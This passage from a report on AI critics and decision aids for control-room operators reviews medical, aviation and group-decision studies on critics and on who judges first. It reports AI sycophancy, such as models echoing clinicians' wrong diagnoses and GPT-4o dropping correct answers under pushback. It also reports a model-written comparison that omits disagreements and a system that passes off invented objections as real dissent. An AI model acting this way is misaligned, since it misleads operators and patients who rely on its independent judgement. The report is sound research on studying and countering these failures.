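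That rule could also lead the critic to object when the crew was right to cut back the injection, as might happen if the pressure transmitter had failed and was reading low. This is another reason for the critic to suggest closing the block valve first, since restoring the full injection would be riskier if the critic were wrong.

### A critic in the blood bank

Two of the more useful tests of critics with professionals come from medicine, although Irandoust cites researchers who doubted that critics would work well in complex fields such as medical diagnosis.

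Before a transfusion, medical technologists identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donor's red cells. They test the blood against sample cells and rule out antibodies that don't fit the results. If they wrongly rule one out early, they may never reconsider it. A critiquing assistant can comment at that point, before they rely on the mistake.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. The group with the system had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across the four test cases (p < 0.000005), although the p-value doesn't show how many errors the system prevented. Because the other group had no decision support, the comparison also doesn't show whether criticism works better than a recommendation.

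A control room would need separate results for cases that the critic's rules cover and cases that they don't. The first would test whether people accept sound criticism, and the second whether they become less careful because the critic hasn't objected. If the critic handles most cases well, a low average error rate could hide a serious problem in the cases its rules don't cover.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

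Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tested a language-model critic called AI Consult on a much larger scale, in almost 40,000 patient visits. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the trial.

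In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to request feedback. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits, and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medications, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. The model returns one of three colours with a reason and a suggested action:

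- **Green** means no concerns, and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns, and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem, and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and leave the decision unchanged.

Much of the design work went into timing. Penda first tried running the check when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Early on, heavy traffic slowed the replies, and engineers reworked the software until replies arrived in under three seconds on average. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower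 reasoning models because late advice was of little use.

For the trial, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the system. After some clinicians left and others were excluded, 57 had access and 49 did not. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The table shows the results from March and April 2025, after clinicians had a month to get used to the system. The error rates are approximations calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

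| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

This is good evidence that a critic can reduce errors in real work, but the ratings have weaknesses. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. They also rated visits from the written record, which AI Consult reads and prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. That explanation is most plausible for history-taking, which had the largest reduction in errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

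Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda reached only about 39 percent of patients in each group for this follow-up. Many primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so this measure would probably miss a modest improvement in treatment.

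The clinics also had far more errors to correct than a control room would. When about a third of diagnoses contain an error, even a mediocre critic will raise many useful objections, but most of its objections to an expert crew's decisions would be wrong.

### Getting people to act on criticism

AI Consult had little effect at first. In the opening month, clinicians with access made only 6.4 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 4.3 percent fewer treatment errors, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Korom and colleagues also tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, which was possible because the system ran invisibly for clinicians without access. The rate started at 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were resolving few more problems than those who didn't.

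Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic explained the system and coached others, and managers told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent in the other group. Clinicians with AI Consult also triggered red alerts in fewer visits, down from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that they learned to avoid some common mistakes.

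The campaign probably made the critic effective, but it also rewarded clinicians for agreeing with the critic. A clinician's rate fell, which counted as progress, whether they corrected a real error or gave way to a false alarm. A plant that graded its operators this way would make them more likely to accept both good and bad challenges, when it needs them to tell the two apart.

The physicians' ratings give some idea of how many alerts were false. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2 percent of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis, compared with 35.3 percent for yellow and 20.5 percent for green. The colours were therefore informative, but physicians found no clinically meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. This share can't be applied to all red alerts, because clinicians who had fixed a real error would usually have cleared the alert.

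The green tick is the more worrying signal for a safety-critical setting. Penda added it so that clinicians would know they could move on instead of waiting to see whether a warning would appear. About one in five diagnoses marked green still contained an error. For investigations, the tick reassured clinicians without evidence, because errors were about as common in green visits (30.7 percent) as in yellow (32.5 percent) and red (29.4 percent).

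Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's patient-safety reports in which the system's advice had actively caused harm. In an earlier audit, Penda's own quality team found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases from the system's first version. Finding none in 99 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarizes a study of language-model decision support in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but actively harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8 percent of encounters. Nearly half of these recommendations concerned inappropriate medication, and almost a third left out a critical alternative diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59 percent of those encounters, or about 4.6 percent of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm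 to patients.

A plant should ask for figures like the 59 percent because they measure how often professionals follow bad advice in ordinary work. This figure should be compared with the share of good advice the clinicians adopted. If that share was also about 59 percent, the clinicians were not distinguishing good advice from bad.

### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

An assistant can criticise a plan only after the operator has made one. *Evaluative AI*, an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, helps people while they are still deciding. The system presents the evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering, but makes no recommendation.

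The evidence can be expressed as likelihood ratios. The invented figures below compare two explanations of the readings at Three Mile Island. Either the relief valve is stuck open, or it is shut and the system holds too much water.

| Reading | Chance if stuck open | Chance if shut and too full | Ratio in favour of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve light is out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pressurizer level is rising | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
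| Pressure is low | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Pipe downstream is hot | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 |

The two readings that the crew found most convincing, the light and the level, don't favour either explanation. If the readings are independent given the explanation, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 17. An operator who initially put the chance of an open valve at only 5 percent should now put it at 47 percent, which is more than enough reason to close the block valve. The table also shows that the hot pipe is weak evidence once the known leak is taken into account, which is a point in the crew's favour.

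However, the result depends on knowing what the light means. If the designers had wrongly assumed that it showed the valve's position, they might have put the probability of the light being off when the valve was open at 0.05. The combined ratio would then fall below 1, and the operator's estimate would end at about 4 percent. Evaluative AI can make a faulty assumption easier to see, because the light has its own row in the table, but it doesn't correct it.

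Another limitation is that the operator chooses which hypotheses to examine. An operator who believes the transmitter has failed might ask for evidence about three kinds of transmitter fault and never about the valve. The system therefore has to suggest serious alternatives itself, which brings back some of the influence that Miller wanted to avoid.

Le, Miller and colleagues later tested an approach based on such weights of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with it, and relied less on wrong output, than when they received a recommendation. They also rejected correct output slightly more often, which is an expected trade-off when people do more of the reasoning themselves. The experiments did not test plant operators, and an operator who has to act within a minute may not have time for the extra reasoning.

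### Comments during a pilot's planning

Airline pilots sometimes have to divert to another airport because of a technical fault, bad weather or a sick passenger. A conventional aid would rank the airports and recommend one. Zhang and colleagues have studied an alternative that supports pilots throughout the planning. For example, as soon as the pilot starts to consider an airport, it might point out that the runway there is too short, without recommending a different airport.

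In Layton's weather study, pilots who built a route leg by leg noticed a risk that pilots given a complete route tended to overlook, which shows why criticising the operator's plan could help. Comments on each part of a plan keep the pilot reasoning from the situation towards a decision, whereas a finished recommendation tends to make them look for reasons to accept or reject it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of support with pilots in diversion scenarios. Continuous support helped pilots think about factors that the system didn't cover, but pilots decided faster when they had it together with recommendations, so the results do not simply favour withholding recommendations. They suggest that a recommendation interferes less with a pilot's own reasoning if it arrives after the pilot has begun to plan. The study is also more relevant to cockpits than most research on assistants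 that challenge operators, because its participants were professional pilots.

This support works only if the assistant can see the intermediate steps of the operator's plan. A pilot planning a diversion, for example, checks the weather, the runways and the fuel in turn. But a control-room operator can reach a diagnosis in a few seconds from a familiar pattern of alarms, which may leave the assistant no chance to comment beforehand.

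### Devil's advocates in groups

A *devil's advocate* argues against whatever a group is about to decide. People tend to do this badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* reviews research reporting that they struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and that colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. A language model can argue fluently for either side and has no standing in the crew to lose.

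In 2024, Chiang and colleagues gave a critical assistant to teams making risk predictions. The teams examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under some conditions. But *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that conversational agents were better at criticising an AI system's output than at countering a group's prevailing opinion. This limitation may matter in cases like Three Mile Island, where the crew had a prevailing opinion.

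Lee and colleagues then tested a devil's advocate in groups with a hierarchy. They recruited 48 Koreans with experience of online group discussion and formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received part of the payment. Each group discussed two business decisions by text, such as whom to promote, one with the devil's advocate and one without. The devil's advocate, GPT-4o, posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

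| Average rating (1 to 7) | Without devil's advocate | With devil's advocate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.10 | 5.55 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 5.31 | 5.89 | Yes |
| Psychological safety | 5.38 | 5.65 | No |
| Workload | 3.93 | 4.12 | No |

The experiment shows that people liked the discussion and its outcome more, but it does not show that they decided better, because the decisions had no right answer. The most important result for a control room is about psychological safety, or how safe people felt to speak up. Juniors felt much less safe than seniors in both conditions, and hearing a machine disagree with the seniors did not significantly change that.

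*Enacting Constructive Conflicts* also measured whether people reconsidered their plans rather than whether the plans were correct. In the study, 45 design students drafted a redesign of a city's website for reporting problems. They then either reflected on their own, worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, or received objections from an AI agent. The agent raised four objections, such as that the design might harm a particular group, and four more after the student had marked which were useful.

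Students with the prompts or the agent reconsidered and improved more of their ideas than students who reflected alone. The agent also led students to generate and discard more ideas than the prompts did. But the questions evidently caused much of the reconsideration, whether or not an agent asked them. A plant that only wants its crews to consider a second diagnosis might get much of the benefit from questions printed on a card.

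### Better decisions or more agreement

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a task with a right answer. They put 414 people recruited online into groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member privately held two more. The researchers arranged the private facts so that each member initially favoured a different candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew.

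Some groups had a GPT-5 facilitator that could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. One model scored each of these actions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment, and a second model wrote a message if the highest score was above 70. Devil's advocacy scored highly when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. The facilitator did not have the facts about the candidates.

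Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the best candidate. With a facilitator, 26 of 46 did, whether it messaged members privately or addressed the whole group. The facilitator that addressed the whole group also led members to share more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 of a possible six, compared with 1.7.

This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating, but the measure required groups to be both right and unanimous. A group in which two members chose the best candidate and one did not counted as a failure. The odds of unanimous agreement on any candidate, right or wrong, were also at least four times as high in facilitated groups. Suppose half of the unaided groups, 23 of 46, were unanimous. Then 15 of those were right and 8 were wrong. At the reported odds for private facilitation, about 37 facilitated groups would have been unanimous, with 26 right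 and 11 wrong. Unanimous groups would have been right slightly more often, 70 percent of the time instead of 65, but more groups would have agreed on a wrong choice.

The 50 percent figure is only an illustrative assumption, so the true split could be better or worse. Still, unanimity is less useful in a control room than on a hiring committee. The crew at Three Mile Island agreed too much, and one member who still doubted the diagnosis would have been valuable.

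The experiment also can't show what the devil's advocate contributed, because most groups that received an objection also had a summary. The task may have suited the facilitator too, because members started out favouring different candidates, so someone in the group already had a reason to question each choice. Córdova and colleagues suggest testing groups whose members all lean towards the same wrong answer, which would be much closer to a crew misled by one gauge.

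### Assigned and sincere dissent

An adviser known to object to everything conveys nothing by objecting, just as one that always agrees conveys nothing by agreeing.

The formula for an echoing assistant also works in reverse. If an assistant objects to order with probability *d*, and otherwise judges a yes-or-no question independently with accuracy *a*, the likelihood ratio of an objection, in favour of the operator being wrong, is

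[d + (1 − d)a] ÷ [d + (1 − d)(1 − a)]

Suppose the assistant's judgement is right 90 percent of the time (a = 0.9) and the operator starts out 70 percent sure of the plan. If the assistant objects only when it disagrees (d = 0), an objection should lower the operator's confidence to 21 percent. If it is instructed to object in half of all cases, whatever its own judgement (d = 0.5), an objection should lower confidence only to 57 percent. If it is instructed to object every time (d = 1), confidence should stay at 70 percent. An operator who doesn't know about the instruction may give way far too readily, while one who does may start ignoring all objections, including those the assistant would have raised anyway.

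A trigger based on group behaviour has a related problem. The facilitator in the hiring experiment was more likely to object when members agreed quickly. Quick agreement may be a warning sign among strangers with different information, but in an experienced crew it often means that everyone has recognised a familiar fault. An assistant with this trigger would then object mostly to correct diagnoses.

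The reasons an assistant gives for an assigned objection can be evidence. An assistant instructed to argue that the relief valve is open will do so whatever the readings show, but it can truthfully cite a hot pipe only if the pipe is hot. The operator should therefore disregard the objection itself and look at what the assistant found. If its best argument is that indicator lights sometimes fail, the operator has a modest reason to be more confident that the valve is shut. This works only if the assistant has searched all the readings and reports them truthfully, and if the operator has time to check.

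An assistant can also voice a person's sincere dissent. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a group member privately send an objection to a language model, which rewrites it and presents it to the group as its own. A junior operator could use such a system to question a supervisor's diagnosis without being identified, but Lee, Kim and colleagues have not yet evaluated it.

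If nobody has sent an objection, the system generates one. The group can't tell invented objections from real ones, so a real one becomes much weaker evidence that the decision is wrong. Suppose the junior would privately object to 60 percent of the group's wrong decisions and 10 percent of its right ones. A group that was 70 percent sure of its decision should drop to 28 percent if it knew the objection was real. If an objection appears every time, its appearance should not change the group's confidence. Lee and colleagues could have the system speak only when someone has a real objection, but the invented ones also protect the junior's anonymity. Without them, the supervisor in a crew of four would soon guess who was objecting.

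## Who judges first, and who sees what

Hiding who raised an objection changes how much weight a crew gives it. Whether the operator and the assistant can see each other's answers also matters. An *independent assessment* is a judgement made without seeing the other party's. A control room can lose that independence if the operator reads the assistant's diagnosis before working one out, or if the assistant reads the operator's diagnosis before replying.

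### Four procedures

Suppose the pressure in a cooling system is falling because of either an open relief valve or a faulty transmitter. A control room could use its assistant in four ways:

- **Assistant first.** The assistant gives its diagnosis before the operator has settled on one.
- **Operator first, disclosed.** The operator decides that the transmitter has failed and tells the assistant so when asking for its view.
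- **Operator first, hidden.** The operator records "transmitter" where the assistant can't read it, then looks at the assistant's diagnosis.
- **Separate answers, compared.** The operator and the assistant each record a diagnosis, and a program shows where they differ.

| Procedure | Operator's deference to the assistant | Assistant's echo of the operator | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant first | Highest, because the operator has no answer yet to set against it | None, if the question contains no theory | Usually shortest |
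| Operator first, disclosed | Lower | Highest | Longest, because the assistant has to wait for the operator |
| Operator first, hidden | Lower | None in the first reply | In between, because the assistant can work while the operator thinks |
| Separate answers, compared | Lower, but depends on what the display shows | None, if the comparison comes after both answers | Similar to hidden, and quicker when the answers match |

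The times depend mostly on when the assistant can start. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator needs 60 seconds to reach a diagnosis, 10 to enter it and 20 to compare it with the assistant's, which takes 15 seconds to produce. If the assistant has to see the operator's diagnosis before it starts, the total is 105 seconds. If the diagnosis is hidden from it, the total is 90, because the assistant can start when the alarm sounds and finish before the operator does. If the assistant goes first and the operator spends 30 seconds checking its answer, the total is 45. Hiding the diagnosis therefore adds no time. It takes longer than letting the assistant go first because the operator has to make a diagnosis, record it and compare it with the assistant's.

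### Seeing the assistant's answer first

Physicians also deferred more to an AI's diagnosis when they saw it before forming their own, especially when it came with a convincing explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the study, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary-care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Fluent explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

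Offering several candidate answers doesn't necessarily prevent this. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, raters saw up to three answers from a language model, in random order and without its confidence. On questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, groups of three raters were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent with it. Overall accuracy barely changed, because groups with help did better where the model was right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish cause.

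More deference can still mean better decisions if the assistant is good enough. *Who Goes First?* compared veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings straight away with others who recorded a provisional reading first. On the findings with the least expected disagreement, *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports these accuracies:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's findings shown straight away | 96% | 62% |
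| Provisional reading first | 94% | 66% |

Recording a reading first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. At those rates, it would produce a net gain only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was 94 percent accurate across all findings. Both differences are uncertain because the standard errors are large. Still, people at a plant who record their own judgment first will probably reject some good advice as well as some bad.

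Other medical studies do not consistently favour one order. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, in which simultaneous review outperformed handing a case from one party to the other. In simultaneous review, clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment, so the result does not support letting the AI replace that assessment. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that accuracy improved substantially both when physicians diagnosed first and when they used the AI throughout.

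### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* is a step in a procedure or interface that makes a person think before accepting advice. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report the best-known test with an AI system in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed data from 199 Americans, recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

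Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was uncertain. Three other designs forced some thought by making people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. Some people worked without AI. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
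|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (no AI) | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by 16 points, but it did not raise overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. If the answer-first group's initial answers were about as accurate as those of people with no AI, many in that group must have given up a right answer after committing to it.

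The forcing designs were somewhat unpopular, and participants found them more complex than the ordinary designs. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. However, average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system again were not significantly lower with forcing. A plant should therefore expect some complaints, and should not drop a forcing step based only on a satisfaction survey.

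Forcing also helped some people more than others, at least on the harder part of the task. Buçinca and colleagues measured people's *need for cognition*, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. A fully correct answer had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people high in need for cognition. The rise among people low in it, from 3 to 6 percent, was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient. In a control room, prompting operators to look again might therefore help most of them notice that something is wrong, but help fewer of them work out what to do about it.

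### Telling the assistant what the operator thinks

Operators who make their own judgment and then share it with the assistant get some protection from the assistant's mistakes, but they expose it to their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with putting the assistant first. Seventy US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 given special instructions. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote an analysis first, then pasted it into the AI together with the case.

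| | Assistant first | Physician first, disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

Physicians in the disclosed group averaged 75 percent with ordinary resources, before they consulted the AI, so both procedures improved on ordinary resources alone. The 3-point difference between the procedures was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the assistant-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The difference in time became significant, at 92 seconds, when Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

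These results seem to favour the assistant-first procedure, but the AI alone averaged 87 percent, so following it was usually a good policy. The average score doesn't show how physicians would have done with an assistant that was wrong more often. The overlap figures, from a sample of 58 cases, are more troubling for the disclosed procedure. Although the AI had instructions to disregard the physicians' answers, in many cases it repeated their own diagnoses to them when they had asked for a second opinion. After consulting the AI, they improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36 percent of cases and made them worse in 8 percent.

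In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse AI models do when they see a wrong opinion. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 variants of eight models, first without and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. They told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list left out the true diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting lost none. When the clinician's list contained the true diagnosis, the models did 20.4 points better, partly because they could copy it. A copied diagnosis would raise a model's score without giving the clinician any new information.

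GPT-5, without extended reasoning, included the true diagnosis 75.5 percent of the time when working alone and 65.1 percent after seeing a clinician's misleading list. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning closed this gap, and the model still benefited from good lists. A plant could have its software add such a statement to every question. The statement probably has to express doubt outright, because Dubois and colleagues found that "I believe" drew nearly as much deference as "I am convinced".

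### A judgement the assistant cannot see

Published advice appears to conflict on who should judge first. *Sycophancy*, a reference page on AI in nuclear operations, tells operators to consult the assistant before giving their own view, so that it can't simply agree with them. Cognitive forcing and the skin-diagnosis study support the opposite order, because people are better at resisting a wrong answer if they have already thought about the problem.

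The conflict comes from treating *forming* a view and *stating* it to the assistant as the same step. The reference page gives two versions of its rule, that operators should consult the AI before forming an assessment and that they should consult it before stating one. Only stating a view can influence the assistant, so an operator can form a view, record it where the assistant can't read it, and then open the assistant's answer. This keeps the operator's view from influencing the assistant's first answer and gives the operator something to compare that answer with.

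If a plant has time for only one of these protections, the choice depends on how good its operators are. Suppose an assistant that judges independently makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 90 percent of them right.

| | Operator right 70% of the time | Operator right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wrong, assistant right (an echo could hide the error) | 270 | 18 |
| Operator right, assistant wrong (deference could spoil the judgement) | 70 | 98 |

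An assistant that echoes does more harm to a novice, so the assistant-first procedure may suit training exercises for people still learning to diagnose. An expert crew makes more sound judgements that the assistant could spoil, so it gains more from committing to its own judgement first. But the expert's 18 errors may include the most dangerous ones, because they are the faults that a good crew failed to recognise. That is a good reason to use both protections when there is time.

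*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which used kidney specialists' cases, comes close to the hidden procedure. Clinicians saw "frozen" suggestions that the model had produced in advance, so the clinicians' opinions could not influence them. The right diagnosis was among the top three for 57.5 percent of assisted answers, compared with 37.2 percent of unassisted ones. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the AI's. The trial did not compare frozen suggestions with a live conversation, and its unassisted group had no other resources to consult, so we don't know how much the format itself contributed. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent, so clinicians also rejected much correct advice.

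Hiding the record is not enough if the assistant can infer the operator's diagnosis another way. Asking how to switch to the backup transmitter reveals it, and so does making the switch if the assistant reads the control log. The plant could instead send a standard question, such as "Pressure is falling. What could explain this?", with instrument readings from before the operator's first action.

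The assistant also stops being independent once the operator argues with it. In another test by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97 percent of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 became much harder to mislead as its reasoning setting increased, but also much harder to correct. The screen should therefore keep the assistant's original answer visible during later discussion, so the crew can see whether the answer changed because of a new reading or only because someone insisted.

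### Showing where the answers differ

A display that compares two separate answers can save the operator from searching a long reply for the point of disagreement. Everett and colleagues' system displayed each diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and the evidence for and against it. But either the physician or the AI had always seen the other's answer before giving its own. The same model also wrote the comparison, and omitted it in 10 percent of the cases in which the physician went first. If operators choose their diagnosis from a list of fault types, an ordinary program can compare the answers, which avoids relying on a language model that might understate the difference.

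What the display shows also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which online raters checked factual claims with different amounts of help from an AI. On 280 claims about which the AI was unsure, people working alone were right 69.3 percent of the time. Seeing only the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3 percent, and did not reduce accuracy on claims the AI had judged wrongly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate on those claims. A control-room display could apply this by first showing the reading that distinguishes the two diagnoses, such as the temperature of the pipe downstream of the relief valve, and only then showing the assistant's conclusion.

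In a later round, when raters had more practice, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, reduced it. A display that helps new operators may therefore need to change or be removed as they gain experience.

Separate answers can also be combined by rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that aggregating independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and used a majority of human raters otherwise. This rule was right 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues had less success on their safety tasks. Always picking whichever of the two answers was right would have added more than ten points, but the rules could not do this reliably. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and raters, the best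 rules averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

### A second model as a second opinion

A second model used to check the first can make the same mistake. Both may rely on the same faulty sensor or receive the same prompt, with the operator's theory in it. If the second model sees the first one's answer, that answer may influence it as an operator's opinion might. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar training on human preferences.

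Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlap, on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The overlap was 0.60 between two models from the Claude Sonnet and Gemini families, and 0.41 between a model and a group of human raters. The researchers chose tasks that models find difficult, so the overlap may differ in plant diagnosis.

An example shows how much a correlation of 0.60 matters. Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, the second is wrong on 10 percent of the questions that the first gets wrong. With a correlation *r* between their errors,

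chance that both are wrong = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9

At r = 0.60, both models are wrong on 6.4 percent of all questions, so the second model misses 64 percent of the first one's errors. An operator who accepts answers because the two models agree would be wrong about 7 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if the models' errors were independent.

Running one model many times has a similar limit. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This removed occasional mistakes, and the models repeated an average of 5.3 percent of the potentially fatal next steps in a clinician's misleading list, down from 32.1 percent. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still repeated about 30 percent of those steps, because they made the same mistakes in most runs.

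A better second opinion would use different evidence and a different method. One example is Argonne's PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults without relying on a language model. A colleague who has not heard the crew's theory may also be more useful than another language model. A newly arrived supervisor helped in this way at Three Mile Island.

### Practice with an assistant that fails

Operators who know that an aid can be wrong may still not check it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether experiencing an aid's errors first-hand makes operators check it more. Twenty-four people ran a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while others heard only that it might fail. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant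 system data each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

People who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but still not everything they needed to verify the diagnosis. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment had only 24 participants and few wrong actions, so it is better evidence that practice with failures changes checking than that it prevents accidents. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts once operators return to an aid that is nearly always right.

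Practice with wrong diagnoses may not prepare operators for an assistant that agrees with their own. In a simulator exercise, operators could tell the assistant a diagnosis that the instructor knows is false. If the assistant agrees, operators could compare that answer with the one it gives when nobody has suggested a diagnosis. They would learn why they should leave their opinion out of the question.

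### Matching the procedure to the time available

For a slow diagnosis, such as a gradual leak or a drifting instrument, the hidden record with a comparison display is the best choice on present evidence. It adds about a minute, while a wrong diagnosis can persist for hours. The record should be brief and easy to revise, because people may defend a written answer too firmly. It could contain a fault type, a confidence rating and the reading that would change the operator's mind.

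In a developing upset with only a few minutes to act, the operator could tap one of four or five fault types while the assistant works in the background. If even that would delay an urgent step, the operator should take the step first and record the fault type afterwards. Forced waits are a poor fit here because a plant's condition can worsen during a thirty-second delay that was harmless for Buçinca's participants.

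Of these procedures, only putting the assistant first suits decisions that must be made in seconds, because the operator has no time to record a judgement beforehand. An alert computed from sensors alone, such as a collision warning, can't echo the operator. But crews can't avoid deferring to it, so it has to be reliable and narrow in scope, and they need to have practised their response. A language model that needs several seconds to write a paragraph should not be used until the immediate danger has passed.

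The evidence for these recommendations is indirect. The physicians spent more than ten minutes on a typical case, and the raters and meal-planning participants had at most a small payment at stake. Bahner and colleagues simulated a spacecraft's life-support system rather than a plant. A simulator trial with licensed crews would need to time each procedure as well as score it, since a hidden record that takes 10 seconds to make in a quiet office could take much longer with 50 alarms sounding.

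## When an assistant should challenge, and who decides

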